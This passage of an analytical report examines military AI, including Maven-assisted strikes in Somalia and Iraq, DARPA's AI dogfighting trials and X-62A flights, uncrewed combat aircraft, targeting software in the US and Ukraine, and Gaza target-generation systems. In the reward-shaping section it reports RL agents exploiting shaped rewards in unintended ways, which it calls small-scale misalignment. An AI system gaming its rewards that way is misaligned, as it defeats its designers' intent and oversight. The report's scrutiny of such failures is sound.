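| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths corresponds to the increase in the number of strikes, although the headline of The Intercept's investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, suggests a link to AI. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, the later period's 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The change in the share of harmful strikes is also uncertain because the numbers are small. One in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is about nine,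 and four more harmful strikes in that period would have brought the share to one in five.

The rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017 President Trump signed a directive that made parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". Under President Obama, American forces could generally target only those suspected al-Shabaab members who posed a threat to the United States. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that the directive let them kill anyone they judged to be a member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand. The administration also relaxed a requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike.

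The timing also points to the rules. Purkiss (2018), of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than triple the previous year's total. Almost all of that year fell before Maven could have had any effect. The "before" period therefore combines about fifteen months under the old rules with nine under the new ones. Comparing those nine months with the nine that followed would hold the rules roughly constant, though the numbers would be small.

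The comparison has two further problems. The special forces at first disconnected the software, so some of the strikes in the "after" period took place without it. It is also not always clear whose aircraft carried out a strike in Somalia. A UN analysis reported by Horn Diplomat counted 74 air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017, of which 14 were "US supported".

Even with these other factors, Maven may have caused some of the additional strikes, because its purpose was to find more targets faster. The investigation acknowledges the other factors, and its firmer claim is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that claim, but they would look the same if the software had made each strike a little safer while the looser rules made strikes more dangerous.

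Palantir replied that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article contains no response from the Pentagon, which had earlier reported far fewer civilian deaths in Somalia than Airwars does. The Pentagon told Congress that its operations there caused no civilian casualties in 2017, which Amnesty International disputed, according to Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019). US Africa Command also acknowledged no civilian deaths or injuries for 2019, but The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents in which the command had logged seven reports of at least 18 civilian casualties in the first half of that year. A Pentagon investigation accepted that a woman and a child had died in a 2018 strike but concluded that the forces involved had followed procedure, according to The Intercept (2023).

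The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, and it may not have a record. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a military spokesperson who said in March 2026 that there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part in specific air strikes. If that is true, the Pentagon could not compare strikes with and without Maven.

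## AI fighter pilots, from simulator to aircraft, 2019–2026

In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Air Combat Evolution to develop software that could fly a fighter jet in combat. It started with the dogfight, a close-range fight in which each pilot manoeuvres to point a gun at the other. Tim Grayson, who ran the DARPA office in charge, called dogfighting "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well", as Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports. The rules are fixed, a computer can simulate the physics, and the winner is clear. Grayson thought machines were still a long way from managing a whole battle.

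### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA first held a competition in simulation, the AlphaDogfight Trials. It chose eight teams, from large defence contractors to a four-person firm, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), by the laboratory's engineers DeMay, White and colleagues, describes both in detail. Each team wrote an agent, a program that observes a situation and chooses actions. Every agent flew the same F-16, simulated with JSBSim, an open-source model of how aircraft fly. The simulation ran much faster than real time, so an agent could practise far more than any pilot.

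In each fight, an aircraft's only weapon was a gun with no bullets or trigger. It automatically damaged the opponent for as long as the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and within one degree of where the aircraft's nose was pointing. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or flew below 1,000 feet. If neither aircraft had lost after five minutes, the fight was a draw.

At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled just to fly. By January 2020, pilots who watched them thought they recognised basic fighter manoeuvres. The final was held online in August 2020 because of the pandemic. The teams first faced the laboratory's own agents, the simplest of which flew straight at a fixed speed. They then faced one another, and in the knockout rounds Heron Systems, a small company, beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 and Lockheed Martin 16–4.

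Heron's agent, Falco, then fought an Air Force pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. Banger used replica controls and a virtual reality headset. Falco won all five fights in a total of about ten minutes. It turned hard towards Banger at the start of each one and scored as the two aircraft closed head-on. The fifth fight lasted longer than the others. In that fight, Banger dived towards the minimum altitude, a limit that earlier versions of Falco had often broken.

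### How Falco learned

Heron trained Falco by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error and doesn't need demonstrations of good flying. The agent receives information such as the position and speed of both aircraft, then sets the controls. The simulator returns a number, called the reward, which is higher when the agent does well. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat choices that led to high total reward. After enough repetitions, the agent has a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation it might meet.

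An agent needs opponents of the right strength, because it learns little from one it always beats or one that always destroys it at once. Self-play solves this by having the agent fight copies of itself, which improve as it does. But the agent may learn to beat only its own style. The Johns Hopkins laboratory therefore kept a collection of frozen earlier versions of its agent. The newest version fought these, meeting the stronger ones more often, and joined the collection once it won often enough.

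Heron used a broader variant, a league of 102 agents with different rewards, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. According to The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*, the developers wanted to stop their agent specialising in one type of opponent. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, thought the league was why Falco could beat every opponent, including the human.

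Training took about five weeks and at least 4 billion examples, which Aviation Week equates to 30 years of flying. The examples were more likely single moments within fights than the "billions of dogfights" the magazine also mentions, since 4 billion one-minute fights would last more than 7,000 years.

Bell also credited Falco's smooth flying. Falco set its controls about ten times a second, while many competitors seemed to set theirs fifty times. When Falco and Lockheed Martin's agent flew straight at each other, both did damage, but Lockheed's aircraft kept slipping off target for fractions of a second. The event's commentators spoke of Falco's "superhuman aiming ability", which is a fair description if it refers only to aim.

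### Lockheed Martin's agent in detail

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain how Lockheed Martin built the agent that came second. They start from the simulator's damage rule. If the opponent is in the line of fire at a distance of *d* feet, then

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500, for d between 500 and 3,000

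At 1,000 feet this gives 2000/2500 = 0.8, and at 2,500 feet it gives 500/2500 = 0.2, so the closer shot does damage four times as fast. The damage is zero outside the 500 to 3,000 foot range.

The simulator rewarded only damage, which made it hard for an untrained agent to start learning. The line of fire covers about one 13,000th of all the directions in which an aircraft could point, so an agent that moved its controls at random would almost never score, and almost nothing it did would affect its reward.

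The team therefore used reward shaping, which means adding smaller rewards for steps that usually lead to success. With advice from fighter pilots, it rewarded the agent for getting behind its opponent and closing in from there. It penalised the agent for entering the opponent's line of fire, flying too low or coming so close that it might overshoot. One of the simpler formulas penalises the agent for pointing away from its opponent:

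penalty = −(θ / 180)^(4/9)

Here θ is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and the opponent. At 18 degrees the penalty is 0.36, and at 1.8 degrees it is 0.13. Without the exponent the penalties would be 0.10 and 0.01, so the agent would gain much less by correcting the last few degrees.

DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping has two drawbacks: the agent may collect the extra rewards in ways its designers never wanted, and it may miss better tactics because the designers have already prescribed part of the solution. For example, an agent rewarded for closing the distance would score well by racing up behind its opponent and flying past, so Lockheed's team reduced that reward at short range. Such behaviour would be misalignment on a very small scale, and it was easy to correct. Experts, including a former pilot, watched recordings of the fights, and the team adjusted the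 formulas until the behaviour looked right.

No single set of rewards worked best everywhere, so the team trained three policies separately.

| Policy | What earned the most reward | Resulting style |
|---|---|---|
| Control zone | A position behind the opponent that it cannot escape | Patient pursuit |
| Aggressive shooter | Hits from any direction, especially at close range | Damaging shots that leave it open to a counter-move |
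| Conservative shooter | Hits from any direction, equally at all distances | Holds a scoring position and avoids enemy fire at any range |

Each of the three policies sets the controls fifty times a second. A fourth policy, the selector, chooses ten times a second which of the three should fly. The team first trained the three policies for up to a month each, then froze them and trained the selector for up to a week. The selector's reward stayed close to the damage rule, so that the combined system would aim to win fights and not just fly well.

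The combination worked better than its parts. The team tested successive versions in 300 fights each, 100 against each of three opponents. The first version, which had only two policies to choose from, won 157 and lost 105. The version that entered the final won 191 and lost 57, so most of its improvement came from losing less often. These scores probably overstate the agent's performance, because the team used the same fights to choose its competition entry. The test also evidently favoured the agent under evaluation, since one of the opponents was the first version, which beat its own copy 58–18 when the two should have come out about even.

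Lockheed's agent also won 5–0 against a graduate of the weapons instructor course, mainly with shots from the front and side, so Heron's method was not the only one that could beat a trained pilot. The second result matters because five fights are a small sample. An agent that won only 55% of its fights would still win five in a row about once in twenty attempts.

### What the simulator left out

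The agents received the exact position, speed and orientation of the opposing aircraft, without sensor noise. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that this "perfect state information" was unrealistic. They had designed the pilot's headset to show equivalent information, such as distance and closing speed, but Banger had to read it from a low-resolution display while flying. However, Banger sat in a chair and did not experience the g-forces of hard turns, which would have given the machine an advantage in a real aircraft.

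Safety habits also put the pilot at a disadvantage. In training, American pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take certain head-on shots. The simulator did not enforce these rules, and both sides routinely broke them. Banger thought that years of obeying them made a pilot reluctant to fly so close, and that the AI exploited this. The limits would not apply in a real war, but pilots would still have trained under them. Software can train in simulation, where collisions harm no one, so the AI might well keep this advantage in combat.

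The fights were also one against one, with guns only and no civilian aircraft present. Most importantly, the agents never had to decide whether the other aircraft was an enemy, which is the decision the crews of USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries got wrong.

Pope and colleagues found that an agent could win a fight on one type of graphics chip and lose the identical fight on another. Given the same inputs, the same network produced outputs that differed by around a millionth, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently. A full fight involves 15,000 control decisions, and each small difference changes the situation in which the agent makes its next decision. In response, the team truncated the agent's inputs to six decimal places and its actions to two. Anyone who certifies such software on a laboratory computer would have to check that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's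 computer.

### Flying a real F-16

DARPA had planned to try the agents on small drones next, but it went straight to a full-sized jet, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. A safety pilot on board can switch the AI off. In December 2022, agents from four developers flew the jet against simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations.

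By September 2023 the programme had made 21 test flights, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to safety-critical software in that time.

One necessary change was to add structural limits before anyone flew with the agents. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the agents had learned to win in simulation without any rule against overloading the airframe. Human pilots already understand that they should avoid manoeuvres that would break the wings, but a reinforcement learning agent learns this only if its reward or simulator accounts for the damage.

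In 2023 the X-62A became the first AI-flown jet to dogfight human pilots, who flew F-16s. The fights began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That figure is probably their closing speed, which would put them just over a second from collision. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during these fights.

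DARPA has not revealed who won. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said that the AI consistently beat human pilots in simulation but that the results in the air were classified. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that the software was safe enough to fly hard and close to another jet without a person having to intervene, but it doesn't establish that the AI fights better than a pilot in a real aircraft. The live fights also stayed out of the range at which the simulated gun did most damage. Its damage rate was 0.4 per second at 2,000 feet, compared with 1 at 500 feet.

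The programme also studied whether pilots trusted the software. DARPA describes L-29 training jets with cockpit sensors that recorded pilots' physical reactions while an AI handled the dogfight. The aim was for pilots to leave the flying to the AI and concentrate on the wider battle. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in an F-16 under AI control. Johns Hopkins APL presented the flight as a sign of growing trust. But as the Patriot shootings showed, trust is useful only if it matches how reliable the system is, and one passenger flight is little evidence that it does.

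### Missiles and real sensors

Later tests moved beyond gun fights. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that its AI had directly controlled the X-62A for the first time, in a project to evade missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes billions of simulated missions run in hours, followed by more than 100 test points (single planned manoeuvres or measurements) in the air. Students at the Air Force's test pilot school also tried out software that monitors whether the agent behaves in flight as it did in simulation, which addresses the problem that the graphics chips had revealed. The company's account gives no figure for how many missiles the agent would have escaped.

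In April 2026 the X-62A made 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. The target was a real T-38, a small training jet. An infrared sensor in a pod on the X-62A tracked the T-38 by its heat, and the AI agent used the track to steer into position to attack. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) presents this as a move away from simulated target data.

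These flights removed the most serious simplification of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which the agent received perfect information about its opponent. But an intercept is easier than a dogfight, because the agent only had to reach a good position against one aircraft whose identity everyone knew. Lockheed Martin, which made both the sensor and the agent, reports 27 successes but not the number of attempts or how hard the T-38 tried to get away.

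A parallel programme tested software that stops an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). The next step is to add a radar. In a 2024 request to industry, the Air Force said it wanted AI to process the radar's raw data and control the radar directly, including in ways that people could not. An agent would then influence the data it receives as well as how the aircraft flies, so a reviewer investigating why it had attacked would have to examine both.

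### Uncrewed combat aircraft

Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that dogfighting was a hard problem on which to learn how to test AI in the air, and never the real goal. The Air Force's first uncrewed fighters, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, will accompany crewed fighters, extend their sensor range and carry extra missiles rather than dogfight. In 2024 the Air Force expected to field more than a thousand of them within a decade.

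The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program has two models, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A. The YFQ-44A first flew in October 2025, semi-autonomously and without a remote pilot steering it (The Aviationist, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*, 2026). The Air Force ordered both models into production in June 2026. It is buying the aircraft and the software that flies their missions separately, so that it can update one without replacing the other (D'Urso, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*, 2026). It picked six companies for the software (Ryan, *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, 2026). However, every new pairing of software and aircraft also needs testing, as Lockheed's experience with graphics chips suggests.

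The YFQ-44A fired its first air-to-air missile in July 2026, at a simulated target. Turkey's Kizilelma drone had already fired two missiles in December 2025, one of them at a real target drone, and an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat had hit a jet-powered target drone later that month (Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*). In October 2026, Singsit reported that an F-22 had directed a YFQ-44A in flight (*F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November from an internal bay, which helps the aircraft stay hidden from radar (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

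The official position on the American aircraft is that a person decides when to fire. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, a U.S. Air Force release, states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". But in the same release General Dale White, who oversees the programme, says the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The July test suggests how both statements can be true. Anduril's software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to attack that target, and the aircraft carried out the remaining steps and fired.

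Whether the pilot or the software chooses the target depends on what "parameters" come to include. A pilot who names one target has decided to attack it, whereas one who defines an area and lets the aircraft attack whatever enters it has left the choice to software. The Air Force's statement rules out the second arrangement, but it is a commitment about one programme, within the Pentagon's wider policy on autonomous weapons. If the commitment changed, the aircraft would still be able to carry out the whole firing sequence.

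Even under the present rule, the operator approves a track on a screen and may have no independent view of the aircraft it represents. In 2003 a false track led to the loss of an F/A-18. DARPA plans for the pilot to act as a "battle manager" who supervises several aircraft at once. A fighter pilot directing four drones would have to check four sets of tracks, possibly while under fire.

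## Shortening the time from sensor to shooter, 2020–2025

A headquarters on the ground may handle hundreds of possible targets a day. Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven, estimated that before the new software, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS. Sensors stored data in incompatible formats, and analysts sometimes worked from printouts from terminals in different places.

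James Andreasen, an American Apache pilot who spent six months with the mission supporting Ukraine's forces, described the US Army's targeting process for West Point's Modern War Institute. A drone crew sees a vehicle, reports the coordinates by radio or chat, and sends a screenshot to a staff section. Someone there enters the target into the command post's map. Intelligence staff may work on it in a second system, and then someone types it into a third, which processes artillery missions. If the result is on a classified network, the drone crew may have no terminal to read it on. Each time someone copies the information, they may mistype a coordinate, and the delay gives the vehicle time to move under trees.

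Staff also had to find out which available units were in range of the target and had suitable ammunition, and then get permission to fire. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, in 2000 General John Jumper, who led the US Air Force's combat command, wanted to destroy newly found targets within "single-digit minutes". Better sensors alone could not achieve this, because they gave people more data to copy.

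### Maven Smart System

Palantir's Maven Smart System puts all these steps on one screen. If the target is a rocket launcher, for example, the system takes in a satellite image of it along with many other feeds. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A computer-vision model draws a yellow box around the launcher, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. The launcher then appears on a map that also shows friendly units. A recommender ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it, and the user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike. The request goes through the chain of command for approval, and the order goes out from the same program. Afterwards, users look at new images of the site and store their assessment of the damage.

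Much of the system is ordinary programming rather than AI, including the parts that merge data and pass on requests. Detection depends on computer vision, with the error rates that Project Maven had already shown. The recommender was weak at first. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that in exercises in late 2023 such software "frequently fell short" of people in proposing the order of attack or the best weapon, according to Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also lists estimates of collateral damage among the targeting tasks that AI tools perform or assist, and a mistake in those estimates endangers civilians more than a mistake about fuel.

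Use of the Maven Smart System spread quickly. A contract in May 2024 extended it to thousands of users at five American commands (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). It had about 50,000 users by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026), though these figures don't show how many people choose targets with it. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). The National Guard's headquarters is also getting access. Newer versions include language models that answer questions about documents.

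### Twenty people and two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters for rapid deployments, shaped the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the summer of 2020, an AI program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. The soldiers agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The exercises progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Engineers changed the software on a 90-day cycle, and soldiers tested each new version. When bad weather made an algorithm less accurate, the soldiers asked the developers to improve it. They also switched algorithms off at times.

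The best-known result of these exercises compares staff numbers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, more than 2,000 people supported an American cell for urgent targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the 18th Airborne Corps matched that cell's performance with about 20. Probasco, who works at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, carried out the study with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the corps itself. The corps supplied data from the system, gave interviews and let the researchers watch its training. The researchers were outsiders, but they relied on a unit that had spent years developing the system and had reason to want it to look good.

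The meaning of "performance" is also unclear. CSET's summary of the study refers to "artillery firing efficiency", which suggests the speed or number of fire missions. Probasco considered operational details unsuitable for publication, and she gives no target count, error rate or measure of civilian harm, which an exercise with practice targets could hardly have measured. The two staff numbers may not be comparable. The 2,000 seem to include people who supported the cell from outside it in 2003, while the 20 seem to leave out the company engineers who worked beside the soldiers. At least 21 companies helped build the system.

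If, as Cukor estimated, the 2,000 people of 2003 spent 3% of their time on analysis, they did as much of it as 60 people working full time. Software that did all the other work instantly would let 60 people replace the 2,000 with no loss of analysis. A cell of 20 could do only a third as much. The figures are too rough to show that the corps skimped on analysis, but faster data handling alone can't easily explain a hundredfold saving.

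### Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva

Ukraine set out to solve the same problem with software that soldiers and volunteers wrote for their own use. Yaroslav Sherstyuk, an artillery officer and self-taught programmer, wrote a phone-based ballistic calculator that developed into GIS Arta. New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023) explains why the system is compared to Uber. Gun crews mark themselves as available, and when a drone, a radar or an observer with a phone reports a target, an algorithm looks for guns that are in range and suit the target, such as a mortar for soldiers in the open. It can assign several guns in different places to one target. Kropyva, another program popular with artillery units, lets a user mark an enemy position on a map and sends it to nearby guns, and neither this nor matching guns to targets requires machine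 learning.

Delta, which covers much more, began as a digital map made by the volunteer group Aerorozvidka, and the defence ministry took it over in 2023, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*. In Andreasen's account, an operator may have thirty live drone feeds open in Vezha, Delta's video tool. Avengers, the ministry's detection software, flags a probable vehicle in one of them. A person looks at it, classifies it only as far as the evidence allows, perhaps just as "car", and publishes it to the shared map with the image, time, coordinates and source. A strike crew nearby can see the entry at once and ask the person who reported it whether the car is still moving. Ukrainian commanders often delegate the authority to attack, so the report doesn't have to go up to a headquarters and back.

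A battalion chief of staff described the time saved with Delta to Méheut and Konovalova (2026) in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report from the front. *….and now something entirely different…*, a newsletter post by xxtomcooperxx, gives the new times for Kropyva and the factors by which they fell.

| Software | Interval | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | Report of a position to first artillery rounds | at least 20 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
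| GIS Arta | Finding a target to assigning a fire mission | not given | 30 to 45 seconds at best |
| Kropyva | Engaging an unplanned target | about 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Kropyva | Deploying a howitzer battery | about 15 minutes | 3 minutes |

The intervals cover different steps, so they can't be ranked. GIS Arta's 30 to 45 seconds end when a crew receives its mission, and the crew then has to load and aim. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine rolls out new howitzer designed for survival in drone dominated war* puts the time from coordinates to first round at about six minutes for one towed gun. A shell fired at a target 25 kilometres away flies for another 75 seconds, according to RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*. For that gun at that range, the whole sequence would take about eight minutes, and the software would account for 45 seconds, less than a tenth of the total.

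Most of this reduction in time probably came from sharing data. In November 2024, Bondar's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* still described AI in Ukraine's forces as experimental and mostly supportive. By then the ministry was reporting that Avengers detected about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. A year later, Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) gave an average of 2.2 seconds per detection and 70% accuracy "for unique units". The phrase presumably means that each vehicle counts once, however many frames it appears in, which is an easier test than finding it in every frame but closer to what an operator needs.

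It is unclear how much of the video the software covers. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, puts the number of video streams in Delta in 2026 at more than 75,000 a day, or over two million a month. It puts the number that Avengers analyses at a little over 100,000 a month. If both figures count streams in the same way, Avengers analyses about one stream in twenty.

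### The arithmetic of review

According to Probasco, Army leaders hope the Maven Smart System will let a unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. Airwars treats this as something the system can already do, citing a former head of the agency that runs Maven's computer vision. That seems doubtful, because Manson said in an interview with GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added.

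At the hoped-for rate, the unit as a whole would make one decision every

3,600 seconds / 1,000 = 3.6 seconds

If 20 people shared the work equally, each would make 50 decisions an hour, which leaves

3,600 seconds / 50 = 72 seconds per decision

This assumes that all 20 people review targets continuously and that one person's judgement is enough. If two people had to check each target, each would have 36 seconds. If only five of the 20 were reviewers, each would have 18 seconds per target. Giving every target the three minutes that the analyst had in Airwars' invented attack would take 50 reviewers.

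Reviewers need not spend the same time on every proposal, however. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 proposals are obvious mistakes, such as rocks labelled as trucks, and a reviewer needs 20 seconds to dismiss each one. The cell would then have nine minutes for each of the other 100. The time saved depends largely on how many false positives are obvious. If a farmer's truck is labelled as an army truck, a reviewer may look at it for the full average of 72 seconds without noticing the mistake.

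Faster detection does not shorten these checks. If 20 people each need 20 minutes to find a target and five minutes to check it, together they can handle 48 targets an hour, and checking takes up a fifth of their time. If software takes over the search, the same people can check 240 targets an hour with the same care. But if the software proposes 1,000 an hour, 760 will be left over every hour. A better detector that proposed 2,000 would only make the queue longer. The commander can let the queue grow, hire about 64 more reviewers and lose most of the saving in staff, or cut the checks from five minutes to 72 seconds. Only the last option makes the unit look faster with no drawback that an exercise would measure.

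Ukraine's arrangement eases this problem because it spreads the checking over many crews and analysts along the front. In June 2026 its troops logged about 200,000 drone strikes in Delta, or roughly 280 an hour for the entire army. The Americans' goal was 1,000 decisions an hour for a single unit, though that count would include decisions to dismiss a target. But having more reviewers does not guarantee that they check carefully. Ukraine rewards units for the hits they record, which gives a crew a reason to decide that a car belongs to the enemy.

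### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On 2 February 2024 American aircraft carried out more than 85 strikes on seven facilities in Iraq and Syria. Five days earlier, an attack on a base in Jordan had killed three American service members. Moore told Bloomberg that Maven's computer vision had helped narrow down the targets. She stressed that the software only found possible targets and didn't verify them. A person checked the result of every step involving AI, she said, and it was usually "pretty obvious when something is off".

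One of that night's strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. His brother Anmar, a nurse, identified the remains, which took the family two days to gather. The US military later accepted that it had killed one civilian in the strikes. In January 2025 it sent the family a letter of condolence that did not explain what had happened. Anmar says the family received no compensation.

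In March 2026 Airwars and the British newspaper The Independent identified al-Rawi as that civilian and asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. If investigators could not connect the strike to Moore's list, their finding no sign of AI is weak evidence that AI was not used. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

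The case is therefore weaker evidence against AI than it may seem. The military has acknowledged the death but has not confirmed that AI played a part. Even if Maven found the car, the detection may have been correct, as it appears to have been at Barisha in 2019. The fatal mistake could have been failing to notice a man standing beside the car, or deciding to strike despite his presence.

Better records could settle such questions. Delta stores the source and history of each object on its map, and a platform that handles a target from detection to order could also record which detection led to which strike. Either the American system kept no such record in February 2024, or the people who answered Airwars did not check it.

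### What the saved time is for

Speed helps most against moving targets. Aerorozvidka began Delta because targets had often gone by the time a chain of radio calls reached the guns. Slow armies are also in more danger. In a 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia, ten Ukrainian drone specialists brought Delta to one side, whose drone forces eliminated two battalions in a day, according to CEPA's *The Heart of War*. The losses were simulated, and the opposing troops had never faced such a system, but the result still suggests that an army that takes 20 minutes to respond to a sighting would be vulnerable to a faster opponent.

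The same argument does not justify hurrying an attack on a building. The Americans had five days to prepare the February 2024 strikes, and many of the targets were command centres and storage sites. For targets like these, faster software would let staff prepare more of them or examine each one for longer.

Supporters of the technology emphasise that it can give staff more time to check a target. Suppose a rocket launcher will stay in place for 20 minutes, and staff need 15 minutes to pass on the report and arrange a weapon. That leaves five minutes to check what the target is and who is nearby. If software cuts the 15 minutes to three, they have 17 minutes for those checks. Analysts could also look at evidence that used to go unread. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command until 2019, recalls "leaving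 a lot of information on the floor" for lack of analysts. Some of that information might have shown that a target was a civilian.

It is unknown whether staffs use the time this way. CSIS thinks the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but its main evidence of productivity is the comparison of 20 people with 2,000, which did not measure rigour. Manson, who interviewed many of the people involved, thinks instead that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding, but she has no error rates either. The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour supports her view, because a unit that adopted it would commit the time it saved to more targets before knowing how long each one needed.

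Commanders could test this in exercises if they measured something other than output. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the system at the 18th Airborne Corps and later led Central Command, judged its developers by the efficiency of targeting. In his Modern War Institute article, Andreasen proposes that the Army measure the time from detection to a *correct* decision and give units decoys, outdated tracks and conflicting classifications. A cell of 20 that took 72 seconds per target could then see how many decoys it had approved.

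## Algorithmic target lists in Gaza, 2021–2026

The Israeli air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks of the 2014 Gaza war and after ten days of the 2021 war, according to officers quoted in *'A mass assassination factory'*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine. Intelligence staff could not research new targets as fast as pilots bombed the old ones. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, in 2021, called this a "human bottleneck" in a book he wrote under a pen name. His solution was target generation, the use of software to list people or places proposed for attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

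The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) relied on such software far more after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, and its Hebrew partner Local Call described three of the systems in articles in November 2023 and April 2024. They interviewed seven Israeli intelligence officers for the first article and six for the second, most of them anonymous. Larger newspapers later interviewed many more people and confirmed much, but not all, of the account.

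### The Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other sites as targets. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that it is built on hundreds of smaller algorithms that search a shared store of intercepted messages, satellite images and social media data. One searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. A former officer said such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst checks each proposal, and a senior officer adds it to the "target bank".

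The Gospel's proposed targets also include the homes of suspected Hamas members. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists "power targets" as well, a category that covers residential towers and public buildings. Intelligence officers said the army destroys these buildings to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas.

Lavender gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024).

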